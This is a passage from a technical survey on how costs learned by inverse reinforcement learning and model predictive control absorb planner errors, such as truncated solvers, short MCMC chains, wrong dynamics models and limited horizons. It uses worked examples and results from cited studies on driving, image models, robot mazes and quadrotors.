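A solver that stops after $K$ steps may not reach the bottom of any valley. Take a bowl-shaped cost $c(x)=\frac{a}{2}(x-m)^2$, with its minimum at $m$. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ from the starting point $x_0$ arrives after $K$ steps at

$$x_K=m+(x_0-m)(1-\alpha a)^K.$$

With $\alpha a=0.1$ and $K=5$, the solver covers only 41% of the distance to the minimum. If the true objective has its minimum at 2 and the solver starts at 0, it stops at 0.82, short of the demonstration at 2. Training can match the demonstration by moving the learned cost's minimum to 4.88, since 41% of 4.88 is 2.

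| Solver steps | Plan on the true objective | Plan on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (as in training) | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 3.18 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 4.29 |
| Until convergence | 2.00 | 4.88 |

Here the demonstrated point lies on a slope of the learned cost, whereas in the double-valley example it was a minimum. Each additional step therefore takes the solver further from the demonstrated point.

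Training could also leave the minimum at 2 and make the bowl ten times steeper, so that a single step lands on 2. Distinguishing this repair from shifting the bowl requires more than one starting point. From $x_0=4$, the shifted bowl brings the five-step solver to 4.36, while the steep bowl still brings it to 2. Training from varied starting plans therefore favours the steeper cost. This is harmless if the planner only looks for the minimum, but if an engineer later adds a hand-written safety term, the learned part will count ten times too much against it. Some methods prevent steepening by fixing the overall size of the weights.

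Better derivatives do not solve this problem. Differentiating through the solver's five steps gives the exact effect of each cost parameter on the truncated plan, but it also makes the learned cost fit the five-step solver even more precisely.

### Choosing a substitute cost for a driving planner

*Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a weak driving planner gains from a cost other than the true one. The researchers designed this cost for an objective they already knew, rather than inferring it from demonstrations. This is the foraging bird's optimal reward problem applied to continuous steering and speed. The planner minimises the substitute cost, and the true cost is used to score the resulting drive, averaged over starting states and the other driver's behaviour.

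In principle, a perfect substitute cost always exists, namely the distance between the planner's commands and the best possible ones. But finding it requires already knowing the best commands, so the "cost" would be a stored plan. Jain and colleagues restricted the search to weighted sums of a few driving features: deviation from a target speed, closeness to the other car, driving on grass, distance from the centre of the nearest lane, and distance from each particular lane. They scaled every set of weights to the same overall size, so the search could change only the balance between features.

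They searched with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that proposes a batch of weight vectors, scores a simulated drive with each, and moves its next proposals towards those that did well. It needs no derivatives, which suits a planner whose output can jump from one local optimum to another when a weight changes slightly. They stopped the search after 85 candidates and kept the best.

The planner planned 5 steps ahead in drives of 15 or 20 steps. It normally started from three plans (driving straight, steering left and steering right), ran 100 steps of gradient descent from each, and kept the lowest-cost result. Each of three scenarios exposed a different weakness.

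| Scenario | Planner's weakness | Driving with the true cost | Driving with the substitute | Fall in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | Short horizon | Slows down and stays in lane | Changes lane | 86% |
| Another car blocks the way to the right lane | Local optimum, only one starting plan | Stays in the left lane | Slows down, then merges behind the other car | 24% |
| Slow car straddles two lanes and will move into one of them | Does not foresee replanning | Slows down and picks a lane arbitrarily | Keeps its speed until the other driver has chosen | 49% |

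In the first scenario, changing lanes raises the cost within the five steps, because the car has to cross a lane line, and most of the benefit comes later. The true cost treats all lanes alike, but the substitute penalises the car for staying in the centre of its own lane. Adding a learned terminal cost to the true cost lowered the true cost of the drives by 60%, and combining the terminal cost with the substitute lowered it by 80%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. However, the substitute alone lowered the true cost by 86%, so these figures show that a substitute improves on a learned terminal cost, but not that the terminal cost adds anything to the substitute.

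The second scenario resembles the removal of the hill in the one-dimensional example. To reach the right lane, the car has to slow down and let the other car go by, but the collision penalty keeps the planner from finding that plan from its single starting plan. The substitute cost lowers that penalty and raises the cost of being far from the right lane, so the cost decreases along the path to the better plan. With this planner, the substitute produced better drives as measured by the true cost, which includes collisions. A planner with more starting plans would not need the lower penalty, and might pass closer to the other car because of it. Jain and colleagues did not test their substitutes with a stronger planner.

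The third scenario involves a weakness that better optimisation cannot fix. The planner plans as if it will carry out its whole plan, though it will replan after one step, when it has more information. The other driver is equally likely to move into either lane, so the planner brakes. The substitute cost reduces the penalty for driving on the lane line and increases the penalty for losing speed. The car then stays behind the other one and takes whichever lane becomes free. Someone who read these weights as preferences would conclude that straddling lanes is acceptable in itself, when the car is doing it to wait for information.

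Jain and colleagues also repeated all three scenarios with a randomly varying crosswind that the planner's model left out. Because CMA-ES scored each candidate in the windy simulator, it could compensate for the wind too, and the substitutes it found did about as well as those for still air.

To check whether the substitutes fit only the one starting state used in the search, Jain and colleagues tested them on 24 new starting states with different positions and speeds, and repeated the test ten times. In the first two scenarios, a substitute chosen on a single starting state still beat the true cost on the new ones. In the third, substitutes chosen on fewer than five starting states were frequently worse than the true cost, and only those chosen on more than five beat it consistently. The planner stayed the same throughout, so the test shows that a correction can generalise to new situations,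 but not that it suits another planner.

For costs learned from demonstrations, the evidence is indirect. Suppose a skilled driver demonstrates the second scenario and training uses this same planner. The planner stays in the left lane when it optimizes the true cost, which doesn't match the driver, but merges as the driver does when it optimizes the substitute. Fitting the cost to the demonstrations would then favor a lower collision penalty for the same reason the search did, but there would be no true objective to check the result against.

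### Maximum-entropy IRL as an energy model

Written out in full, the probability that maximum-entropy IRL gives a plan $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{Z_\theta},$$

where $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Physics uses this formula for the states of a system with energy $c_\theta$, and machine learning calls a model of this form an energy-based model. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case. Fitting such a model to data follows the gradient

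$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\nabla_\theta c_\theta\right]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta c_\theta\right].$$

Gradient descent lowers the cost of the demonstrated plans and raises the cost of plans drawn from the model. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to the feature matching in the taxi study.

The second average is the difficult one. With continuous plans there is usually no way to compute it exactly, so training has to draw samples from $p_\theta$. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that change a sample step by step at random. A common version, Langevin sampling, repeats

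$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla c_\theta(x)+\varepsilon z,$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. This is gradient descent with noise added. With small enough steps, a long enough chain produces samples that follow $e^{-c}$ wherever it started, and the time this takes is the mixing time. A chain that stops earlier still depends on its starting point, like a solver that stops after five steps.

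### What short chains do to the learned energy

The most detailed measurements come from image generation, where photographs replace demonstrations and a neural network computes the energy of an image. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) started every chain from random noise, ran it for at most 100 steps, and treated the results as if they were proper samples. On a collection of celebrity faces, the method had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 23.0, compared with 32.7 for a standard generative adversarial network. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Nijkamp and colleagues still described the method as learning "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", and recommended keeping the short sampler and discarding the energy.

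They then varied the number of steps used in training, using a smaller network and small colour photographs. The third column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Steps | Average slope of the energy | Steps × slope | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 39 | 213 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 39 | 183 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44 | 92 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 49 | 68 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 49 | 65 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49 | 64 |

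The number of steps rises twentyfold, but the product barely changes. Training makes the energy just steep enough for the chain to get from noise to an image in the steps available, as in the repair that made the bowl steeper. The slope therefore depends as much on the chain's length as on the photographs. The FID column is less clear evidence, because Nijkamp and colleagues added more noise to the photographs when the chains were short, to keep training stable. With 100-step chains, raising the noise to the level they used for 10-step chains was enough by itself to raise the FID from 64 to 133.

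Longer chains do not necessarily correct the learned energy. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found that when the noise in each step is too small, doubling the number of steps halves the energy's slope, and the chain still moves in a nearly straight line from noise to image. With the right amount of noise, the energy did come to describe the photographs, but chains starting from fresh noise needed about 20,000 steps. Persistent chains, which resume at each training update from where they last stopped, needed 500. When the energy had been trained with 100-step chains, running much longer chains on it produced oversaturated images with much lower energy than any real photograph.

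Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, proved why this happens. After a running time $k$ from a starting distribution $p_0$, a chain's distribution equals the model's own distribution plus a correction that fades with time. Training stops changing the energy when

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[\nabla_\theta c_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta c_\theta]+\Lambda_\theta(k,p_0),$$

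where $\Lambda_\theta$ is the effect of that correction on the average. The energy has to make up for $\Lambda_\theta$, so this term is absorbed error written out explicitly. Chains with the same update rule, starting distribution and running time as in training reproduce the data's averages exactly. Any other chain has a different correction, and the theorem gives no such guarantee for it.

A one-dimensional case shows the size of the effect. Take the energy $\frac{J}{2}x^2$, whose own distribution has variance $1/J$. If the chain starts with variance $s_0$, then at time $k$ its variance is

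$$s_0e^{-2Jk}+\frac{1}{J}\left(1-e^{-2Jk}\right).$$

Suppose the data have variance 1 and the chains start with variance 4. Training sets $J$ so that the chains' variance at time $k$ equals 1.

| Running time in training | Learned $J$ | Variance at that time | Variance after a very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.48 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |

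All four energies fit equally well under their own training conditions. Short chains have little time to narrow from a variance of 4 to 1, so the learned energy has to be steeper than the true one. If the chains start narrower than the data, the learned energy is too shallow. For example, starting from a single point and running for a time of 1 gives $J=0.80$ and a long-run variance of 1.25. If the running time is less than half the difference between the data's variance and the starting variance, no bowl-shaped energy fits, and training diverges.

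In IRL, an energy that is too steep makes the demonstrator look too consistent. A driver who takes the lower-cost of two routes 73% of the time acts on a cost difference of 1. If training doubles that difference, the model predicts 88%. If all costs grew by the same factor, a planner that picks the lowest-cost route would still make the same choice, but the factors can differ. Suppose the demonstrator's speed has variance 1 and their position in the lane varies independently with variance 0.25, so that the true $J$ values are 1 and 4. Training with chains that start with variance 4 in both and run for a time of 0.5 gives 1.96 and 4.67 instead. The driver weights lane position four times as heavily as speed, but the learned cost weights it only 2.4 times as heavily, which can change which plan is best when the two conflict.

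Agoritsas and colleagues also tested the theory on a Boltzmann machine, an energy-based model of binary variables. They generated data from known couplings between 49 variables, so the test resembles a simulation of IRL in which the true objective is known. Training with one sampling step produced samples as good as training with 50, but recovered the couplings very poorly. With two or more steps, the recovered couplings captured important features of the true ones. Sample quality was therefore a poor guide to whether the learned energy was right. In a separate experiment on photographs, a network trained with 150 sampling steps produced its best images when sampled for 150 steps.

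*Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane, 2021) had earlier reported the same match in simple networks trained with chains of 10 to 10,000 steps. Late in training, each network gave its best samples after about as many steps as its training chains had run. The mixing time grows as the network learns, so a chain that is long enough at the start of training may be too short by the end. The match appears only once the mixing time exceeds the chain length, which took about 1,000 training updates with 10-step chains and about 100,000 with 10,000-step chains.

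Their experiments with handwritten digits also show how a learned cost with separate valleys can be wrong. A network trained with 10-step chains from random starts produced all ten digits in even proportions after 10 steps, but far too many 1s after a long run. Short chains probably have little time to move between valleys, so training can get the proportions right by guiding each chain early on, without getting the valleys' relative depths right. A network whose 10-step training chains started at real digits could not produce digits from random starts at all. Starting a trajectory optimiser at the demonstrated plan during training carries a similar risk, because the solver then evaluates the cost only near the demonstration.

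A large modern network still depends on the length of its training chains, though less than the earlier networks, where long chains ended in unrealistic images. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, trained one with 40 sampling steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its best FID was 3.82, at 60 steps, which is close to the training length but not equal to it. With more steps, up to 120, individual images became sharper and easier to recognise, but they also became less varied, and the FID got worse. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns averages of the energy's derivatives at the end of training, not FID.

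Two other recent methods address parts of the problem. *Energy Matching* (2025) first trains an energy that carries noise to images in a fixed time. With this energy alone, the images get much worse if sampling runs past that time, because nothing holds the samples in place, so a second training stage adds a valley around the data. Kubo and Goto (2025), in *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation*, estimate how much steeper or flatter the energy effectively is under a fast approximate sampler, and adjust the model's scale to match during training. A single scale factor can correct a uniform error in steepness, but it would leave the ratio of 2.4 in the driving example unchanged.

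Lee and colleagues added a training term that penalises energies that are hard to sample. It favours energies on which the short chain reaches low values while its samples stay varied, so the samples match the distribution defined by the energy more closely. If the true objective has a hill that the sampler cannot cross, as the collision penalty was for the driving planner, the term could make training more likely to flatten that hill in the learned cost.

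## How errors in the planner's model of the world change the learned cost

A planner with an unlimited horizon and an exhaustive search still chooses badly if its model of the world is wrong. A learned cost can compensate for the error. The left-turn penalty compensated for a waiting time missing from the planner's model, and the substitute costs of Jain and colleagues compensated for an unmodelled crosswind. But once the planner's model included the wait, the left-turn penalty made it reject a worthwhile turn.

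### A changed cost can make a wrong model optimal

*Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the right changes to the stage and terminal costs in MPC fully compensate for a wrong model, so that MPC still chooses the best actions for the real system.

In reward form, let $f(s,a)$ be the state that action $a$ really leads to and $\hat f(s,a)$ the state the model predicts. (If outcomes are random, averages over the outcomes take the place of single values.) An action's true worth is its immediate reward plus the best that can follow:

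$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma V^*(f(s,a)),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Now give the planner the terminal value $V^*$ and the stage reward

$$\hat R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma V^*(\hat f(s,a)).$$

A one-step planner adds $\gamma V^*(\hat f(s,a))$, the discounted value of the state it predicts. This cancels the same term subtracted in the learned cost and leaves exactly $Q^*(s,a)$, so the planner picks the best action even though it predicts the wrong state.

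The same cancellation works for longer plans. Let $\hat s_0=s$ be the present state and $\hat s_1,\hat s_2,\dots$ the states the model predicts. Each step subtracts the value of the next predicted state, and the following step starts from that state, so the total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\hat R(\hat s_k,a_k)+\gamma^N V^*(\hat s_N)=Q^*(s,a_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma^k\left[Q^*(\hat s_k,a_k)-V^*(\hat s_k)\right].$$

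Each bracketed term is at most zero, and it equals zero when the planned action is the best one for that predicted state. The plan with the highest total therefore starts with the action that has the highest $Q^*(s,a_0)$. Later states in the plan may never occur, but MPC carries out only the first action before replanning from the real state.

Substituting the definition of $Q^*$ shows what the stage reward has absorbed:

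$$\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)=\gamma\left[V^*(f(s,a))-V^*(\hat f(s,a))\right].$$

The fitted reward includes a correction, applied at the current step, for future reward that the model predicts wrongly. If the model is right, the correction is zero and the fitted reward equals the true one.

### Correcting the model afterwards

Suppose an engineer replaces $\hat f$ with the correct model $f$ and keeps the fitted reward. A one-step planner now scores each action at

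$$\hat R(s,a)+\gamma V^*(f(s,a))=Q^*(s,a)+\gamma\left[V^*(f(s,a))-V^*(\hat f(s,a))\right],$$

which counts the correction a second time.

Suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 10, but the model predicts a state with value 6. With $\gamma=0.9$, the action's true value is $1+0.9\times10=10$, and the fitted stage reward is $10-0.9\times6=4.6$. Two other actions, $b$ and $c$, have true values of 12 and 8, and the model predicts the outcomes of both correctly.

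| Stage reward | Model | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Wrong | 6.4 | 12 | 8 | b, c, a |
| Fitted | Wrong | 10 | 12 | 8 | b, a, c |
| Fitted | Right | 13.6 | 12 | 8 | a, b, c |
| True | Right | 10 | 12 | 8 | b, a, c |

With the correct model, $a$ scores $4.6+9=13.6$ and wrongly beats $b$, at a loss of 2, so the better model has made the behaviour worse. A planner using the true reward would have chosen $b$ even with the wrong model.

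Demonstrations alone would not require a reward of exactly 4.6. To match someone who prefers $b$ to $a$ and $a$ to $c$, training has to add more than 1.6 and less than 5.6 to the true reward of $a$. An addition below 2 does no harm after the model is corrected, but anything above 2 ranks $a$ first. Training that leaves equal margins on both sides adds 3.6, the same amount the theorem gives.

In a longer plan, every step adds its own misvaluation. With the correct model, a plan that visits the states $s_0,s_1,\dots$ gets an unwanted extra of

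$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{k+1}\left[V^*(f(s_k,a_k))-V^*(\hat f(s_k,a_k))\right].$$

The extra is harmless if the bracket is the same for every state and action, because all plans of the same length then gain the same amount. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proved that a wrong model with this property also leads to optimal decisions with the true reward, so training has nothing to correct. The harm depends on how the model's errors differ between actions. For example, a model is safe to replace if it undervalues every future by 4, but not if it undervalues only motorways.

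### A cost that favours being far from the target

Gros and Zanon's own one-dimensional example is more extreme. The state $s$ is the distance from a target, and an action $a$ simply adds to it, so the next state is $s+a$. Each step costs $s^2+2a^2$, without discounting. The best action is always $-0.5s$, which halves the distance, and the total cost from then on is $2s^2$. Suppose the model predicts $2s+a$ instead, as if the distance doubled by itself at every step. The stage cost that makes this model optimal is

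$$-5s^2-4sa+2a^2.$$

The weight on squared distance has gone from 1 to −5. The negative weight only cancels the enormous future costs that the model wrongly predicts, although it looks like a preference for being far from the target.

The table follows from these formulas, for a one-step planner with the correct terminal cost of $2s^2$.

| Stage cost | Model | Planned action | True total cost of always acting this way |
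|---|---|---|---|
| True | Wrong | $-s$ | $3s^2$ |
| Changed | Wrong | $-0.5s$ | $2s^2$ |
| Changed | Right | 0 | Grows without limit |
| True | Right | $-0.5s$ | $2s^2$ |

With the changed cost and the correct model, the controller does nothing and never gets closer to the target. A two-step planner instead pushes the state away from the target as hard as its actuators allow, because its total cost falls without limit as the action grows.

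### What the theorem requires

The first condition is that the true value $V^*$ must be finite at every state the model predicts under the optimal policy. Engineers use infinite costs to mark forbidden states such as collisions. If the model wrongly predicts that the best action ends in a collision, no finite correction to the stage cost can make that action's total cost finite.

The planner also needs the right terminal cost. It can do without one only if the horizon is infinite and the discounted value of the last predicted state shrinks to zero under the optimal policy. The one-dimensional example breaks the second condition because the wrong model predicts that the distance grows by half at each step under the optimal action. The equation that engineers normally solve for an infinite horizon then has a different stable solution, the action $-\frac43 s$. Always acting that way has a true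 cost of about $5.1s^2$ instead of $2s^2$.

The hardest requirement to meet in practice is a cost function flexible enough to represent $\hat R$. Gros and Zanon write that suitable parameters do not exist in most non-trivial practical cases, and that computing $\hat R$ directly would require an accurate model, which the engineer lacks. They instead approximate it by using reinforcement learning to adjust the cost based on what happens on the real system. *Convex Neural Network-Based Cost Modifications for Learning Model Predictive Control* (2022) proposes a more flexible cost, a neural network restricted to bowl-shaped functions so that the MPC solver can still handle it.

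Gros and Zanon tested learning on a simulated evaporation plant whose inflow and temperatures fluctuated at random, while the planner's model treated them as constant. Learning adjusted the stage and terminal costs, the limits on the states and a constant offset in the model. It lowered the running cost by about 7%, mainly by keeping the product more concentrated so that random dips broke the quality limit less often. When Gros and Zanon removed the fluctuations, the plant matched the model exactly and learning left the parameters essentially unchanged. This suggests that the earlier changes responded to the model's error and were not a general improvement in the tuning.

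In a second test, with a simpler linear system, random disturbances kept pushing the state past its limit. Learning changed both the cost and the model, but the model did not move towards the true dynamics. When Gros and Zanon held the model fixed, learning corrected for the disturbances mostly by tightening the limits on the state, and the controller performed less well.

Here the learner observed real costs, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has only the demonstrator's choices. The theorem still matters in that setting because it shows that a wrong model with a flexible enough cost can reproduce an optimal demonstrator perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds how much a maximum-entropy learner's performance can suffer, based on how far its dynamics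 differ from the expert's. Because the bound is on performance, it is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that a small error in the dynamics can put the learned reward far from the true one.

Changing the planner's model can also expose ambiguity in the learned reward, even if the training model was correct. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a clear road or a jam. A reward of 2 for the clear road and 0 for the jam has the same average as a reward of 1 for each, so the two cannot be distinguished from choices made under these odds. If a new model puts the chance of a clear road at 90%, the first reward averages 1.8 and the second still averages 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists this redistribution of reward among next states, along with potential-based shaping, as the changes that cannot be detected from behavior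 under the usual models of noisy demonstrators.

### How recent work uses the theorem

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways of combining the two fields and finds that the most common is to put an MPC controller inside the policy that reinforcement learning trains. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) and *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) both follow Gros and Zanon in giving the controller adjustable initial, stage and terminal costs. The second also makes the model adjustable and trains by Q-learning, which fits the controller's predicted total cost to the optimal total cost. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (2026) uses a more specific correction, a penalty added to the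 running cost, and looks for conditions under which the resulting control is optimal for the real system.

Another line of work keeps the cost fixed and changes the model. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) treats the problem for MPC, and Anand and colleagues extend it to decision-making in general. They prove that the model that best fits the data does not necessarily lead to the best decisions. One of their examples is a battery that buys energy at twice the price it sells for, while random imbalances in local supply and demand change its charge. Planning with a model of the average outcome was suboptimal, probably because keeping a reserve has no benefit in a model that ignores the imbalances. An average-outcome model is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs, and close to optimal for many tasks where the goal is to hold a system near a set point. A cost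 learned for such a task may have little model error to compensate for.

Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, built a safeguard against double counting into a controller for district heating. Its cost has a fixed part, such as the price of energy, and a learned part that starts at zero. The controller compares statistics of its own performance with a record of acceptable operation. If performance drifts, reinforcement learning adjusts both the learned part and the model. If that fails to restore performance, the system fits a new model to fresh data and resets the learned part to zero. This removes the corrections made for the old model and keeps the fixed part. The reset is possible only because the two parts were separate from the start, so it wouldn't work for a cost learned whole from demonstrations.

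### Which errors went into the model and which into the reward

When training can change both the model and the reward, either can compensate for the planner's errors. *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examines trained systems to see which one did. The robot's software consists of modules for vision, localization, planning and local control. Each module is a neural network that runs a standard algorithm, so gradients can pass through the whole system, including the planner.

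A robot's models can be trained separately, each to predict its own data as accurately as possible, or end to end, so that the robot's actions match an expert's. In one small example, a robot on a grid has to walk around two puddles to reach an apple. This takes at least six steps of lookahead, but the planner has only four. After end-to-end training, the model of the robot's movement predicted that one move to the right would carry it two cells. This is false, but it lets the planner find a route to the apple within four steps.

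The main experiments used simulated mazes on a 19×19 grid. The robot could move forward, turn left, turn right or stay. It received a reward of 20 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and −0.1 for every other action. Training used five expert trajectories from each of 10,000 random mazes, and testing used 500 new mazes. The table gives the share of test mazes in which the robot reached the goal. The robot knew its position in all rows but the last.

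| Planner's limitation | Trained separately | Trained end to end | Where the correction went |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | None needed |
| Plans only 25 steps ahead | 59.0% | 97.8% | Model overstates how far the robot moves |
| Same motion model everywhere, ignoring walls | 34.2% | 100% | Reward inflates the collision penalty |
| Both of these | 33.2% | 95.0% | Model merges a turn with the next move; reward inflates the collision penalty |
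| Ignores future uncertainty about position | 63.8% | 99.6% | Reward penalises staying still; model breaks symmetries |

A longer stride in the model corrected for the short horizon by letting 25 planned steps cover more of the maze, so the reward did not have to encode any of the planning.

The uniform motion model could not be repaired in the same way, because it makes the same prediction everywhere and so cannot represent walls. With separate training, the robot collided in 65.8% of the mazes. The reward was computed from the map, however, and end-to-end training used it to eliminate all collisions by making them look worse than they are. Combined with a model that does include walls, this reward might cause the robot to take needless detours around them, though Karkus and colleagues did not try this.

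In the last row, the robot's position is uncertain and it senses only the three cells in front of it. The planner accounts for the present uncertainty but assumes that it will vanish after the next action, whatever that action is. Under this assumption, staying still would reveal the robot's position at no cost, and the separately trained robot often got stuck. End-to-end training added a large cost for staying still and changed the model in ways that stopped the robot from oscillating between equally good options. A planner that handled uncertainty properly also reached the goal every time, but sometimes needed more than five minutes.

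In the hardest version, the robot saw only camera images and had a map that left out the furniture. The best separately trained system reached the goal in 89.6% of the mazes and collided in 7.0%. The system with every module trained together reached the goal in 99.4% and collided in 0.2%. Its local controller, a small network with memory that could overrule the planner, learned to steer around objects missing from the map, so some of the correction was in the controller rather than in the model or the reward.

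Karkus and colleagues acknowledge that the gain "comes at the cost of reduced model reusability", and consider this acceptable when no better design is known. That is reasonable for a robot that keeps all its modules. But the same training can leave errors in the reward as well as the model, and we can't tell from the success rates which one has changed.

### Costs fitted on real states and used on imagined ones

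A cost fitted without the planner avoids this problem, but during planning it has to score states that the model predicts, which may not resemble any real state. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured this effect in latent world models, neural networks that turn a camera image into a list of numbers and predict how each action changes those numbers. The task was to reach a goal in a simple environment of two rooms joined by a door.

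The planner originally scored a plan by the squared distance between the numbers it predicted for the final state and the numbers for an image of the goal. This cost stopped rising about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, where the planner could lower it by moving farther away. Singh replaced it with a small network fitted to estimate how many time steps separate two recorded frames. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%, measured over 50 attempts, with no change to Singh's own reproduction of the world model.

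The new cost performed much worse with the original developers' version of the model, whose predictions were less accurate. The table gives the average error, in frames, of the estimated separation.

| World model and cost | Both frames real | One frame predicted by the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's version, cost fitted on real frames | 12.47 | 12.86 | 3% |
| Developers' version, cost fitted on real frames | 10.37 | 18.04 | 74% |
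| Developers' version, cost refitted on both kinds | 7.37 | 8.21 | 11% |

Singh apparently fitted a separate cost for each world model, since the errors on real frames differ. The 74% jump therefore comes from moving between real and predicted states within one model. Singh did not use a cost fitted for one model with the other.

Even after refitting, the planner reached only 34% of the distant goals with the developers' model. It reached 70% with a cruder cost, which estimates the robot's position from the numbers with a linear formula and measures the distance to the goal. A linear formula's errors grow more gradually on unfamiliar inputs than a neural network's do. The study covers one environment and one training run per model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the mechanism could affect any planner that scores its own predictions. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World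 Models* (2026) derives a bound on the error in a plan's total reward. In this bound, the part due to errors in the predicted states can grow with the square of the horizon, while the part due to errors in the reward function grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Refitting on predicted states makes the cost absorb a form of model error again, because it learns to assign correct costs to one model's distorted predictions. Singh's refitted cost was also trained on real frames, and its error on them was lower than before, so it should keep working if the model's predictions become more accurate. A cost fitted only on predicted states would not have this protection.

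In *JEPA-TTT* (2026), a better world model helped a learned reward. The reward was fitted before deployment to observations paired with their task scores, then frozen. When the environment's dynamics changed, the old world model predicted a higher return for a plan that actually did worse. Updating only the dynamics predictor restored the correct order in each case shown. The image encoder was also frozen, so the reward kept receiving the kind of input it was fitted on. Because the reward was fitted to task scores and not to the planner's choices, it had not learned to compensate for the old model's errors, so updating the model did not correct them twice.

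## Giving the same planner more depth or more search after training

Letting a planner look further ahead or search for longer, with the same model and learned cost, should help or make no difference if the cost has not absorbed the planner's errors. If the cost includes a correction for a small search budget, more computation should eventually make the plans worse, as it did with the bowl-shaped cost fitted to five solver steps.

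Real tests are harder to interpret because a longer search is also better at finding plans that look good only because the model is wrong, which can happen even with the true objective. In several of the systems below, training changed only the rule that improves the plan and left the cost fixed, so a failure there cannot come from a cost that absorbed the planner's errors.

### A longer horizon for a quadrotor

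The most direct test used a real quadrotor. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a flight through two gates to a goal and learned how strongly each gate should attract the drone. The stage cost at step $k$ was

$$\theta_1e^{-0.01(k-k_1)^2}\|p-c_1\|^2+\theta_2e^{-0.1(k-k_2)^2}\|p-c_2\|^2+0.01\|u\|^2,$$

where $p$ is the drone's position, $u$ its acceleration, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the gate centres, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ the steps around which each gate matters most. The terminal cost was the squared distance to the goal. The two weights had to add up to 1, so training had only one free number to find.

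The researchers fitted the weights with two different losses. The open-loop loss is the usual squared difference between the planned and demonstrated trajectories. The closed-loop loss compares the demonstrator's actions with what the planner's feedback rule would do in the states the drone actually reached. The open-loop loss gave weights of 0.74 and 0.26, and the closed-loop loss gave 0.45 and 0.55. Both fits used a horizon of 30 steps. The researchers then froze the weights and flew the drone with a horizon of 40 steps. The table gives distances in metres, averaged over five flights.

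| Training loss | Horizon | Closest to centre of gate 1 | Closest to centre of gate 2 | Final distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop | 30 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Closed-loop | 40 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Open-loop | 30 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Open-loop | 40 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.34 |

At the longer horizon, the drone flew closer to the centre of both gates with the closed-loop weights but missed the second gate with the open-loop weights. The longer horizon probably didn't cause the miss, because the drone already passed 0.87 m from the centre of this 1.5 m wide gate at the training horizon. The test also provides little evidence about corrections for short-sightedness, because a 30-step plan covered the whole flight and left hardly anything beyond it for the cost to account for.

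The open-loop weights had a different problem. A power cable tugs at this drone, and its controller corrects for disturbances as it flies. The open-loop loss treats the recorded flight as a fixed plan with measurement noise added, so the learned cost has to account for those corrections. Cao, Xu and colleagues work this out for a small system in which the state moves by $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$. Each of two steps costs $\frac12(\theta x^2+u^2)$, and the final state costs $\frac12x^2$. The best first action removes a fraction $\frac{2\theta+1}{2\theta+3}$ of the starting distance $x_0$. If disturbances $n_1$ and $n_2$ shift the state after the two steps, the open-loop fit gets this fraction wrong by

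$$-\frac{3n_1+n_2}{5x_0}.$$

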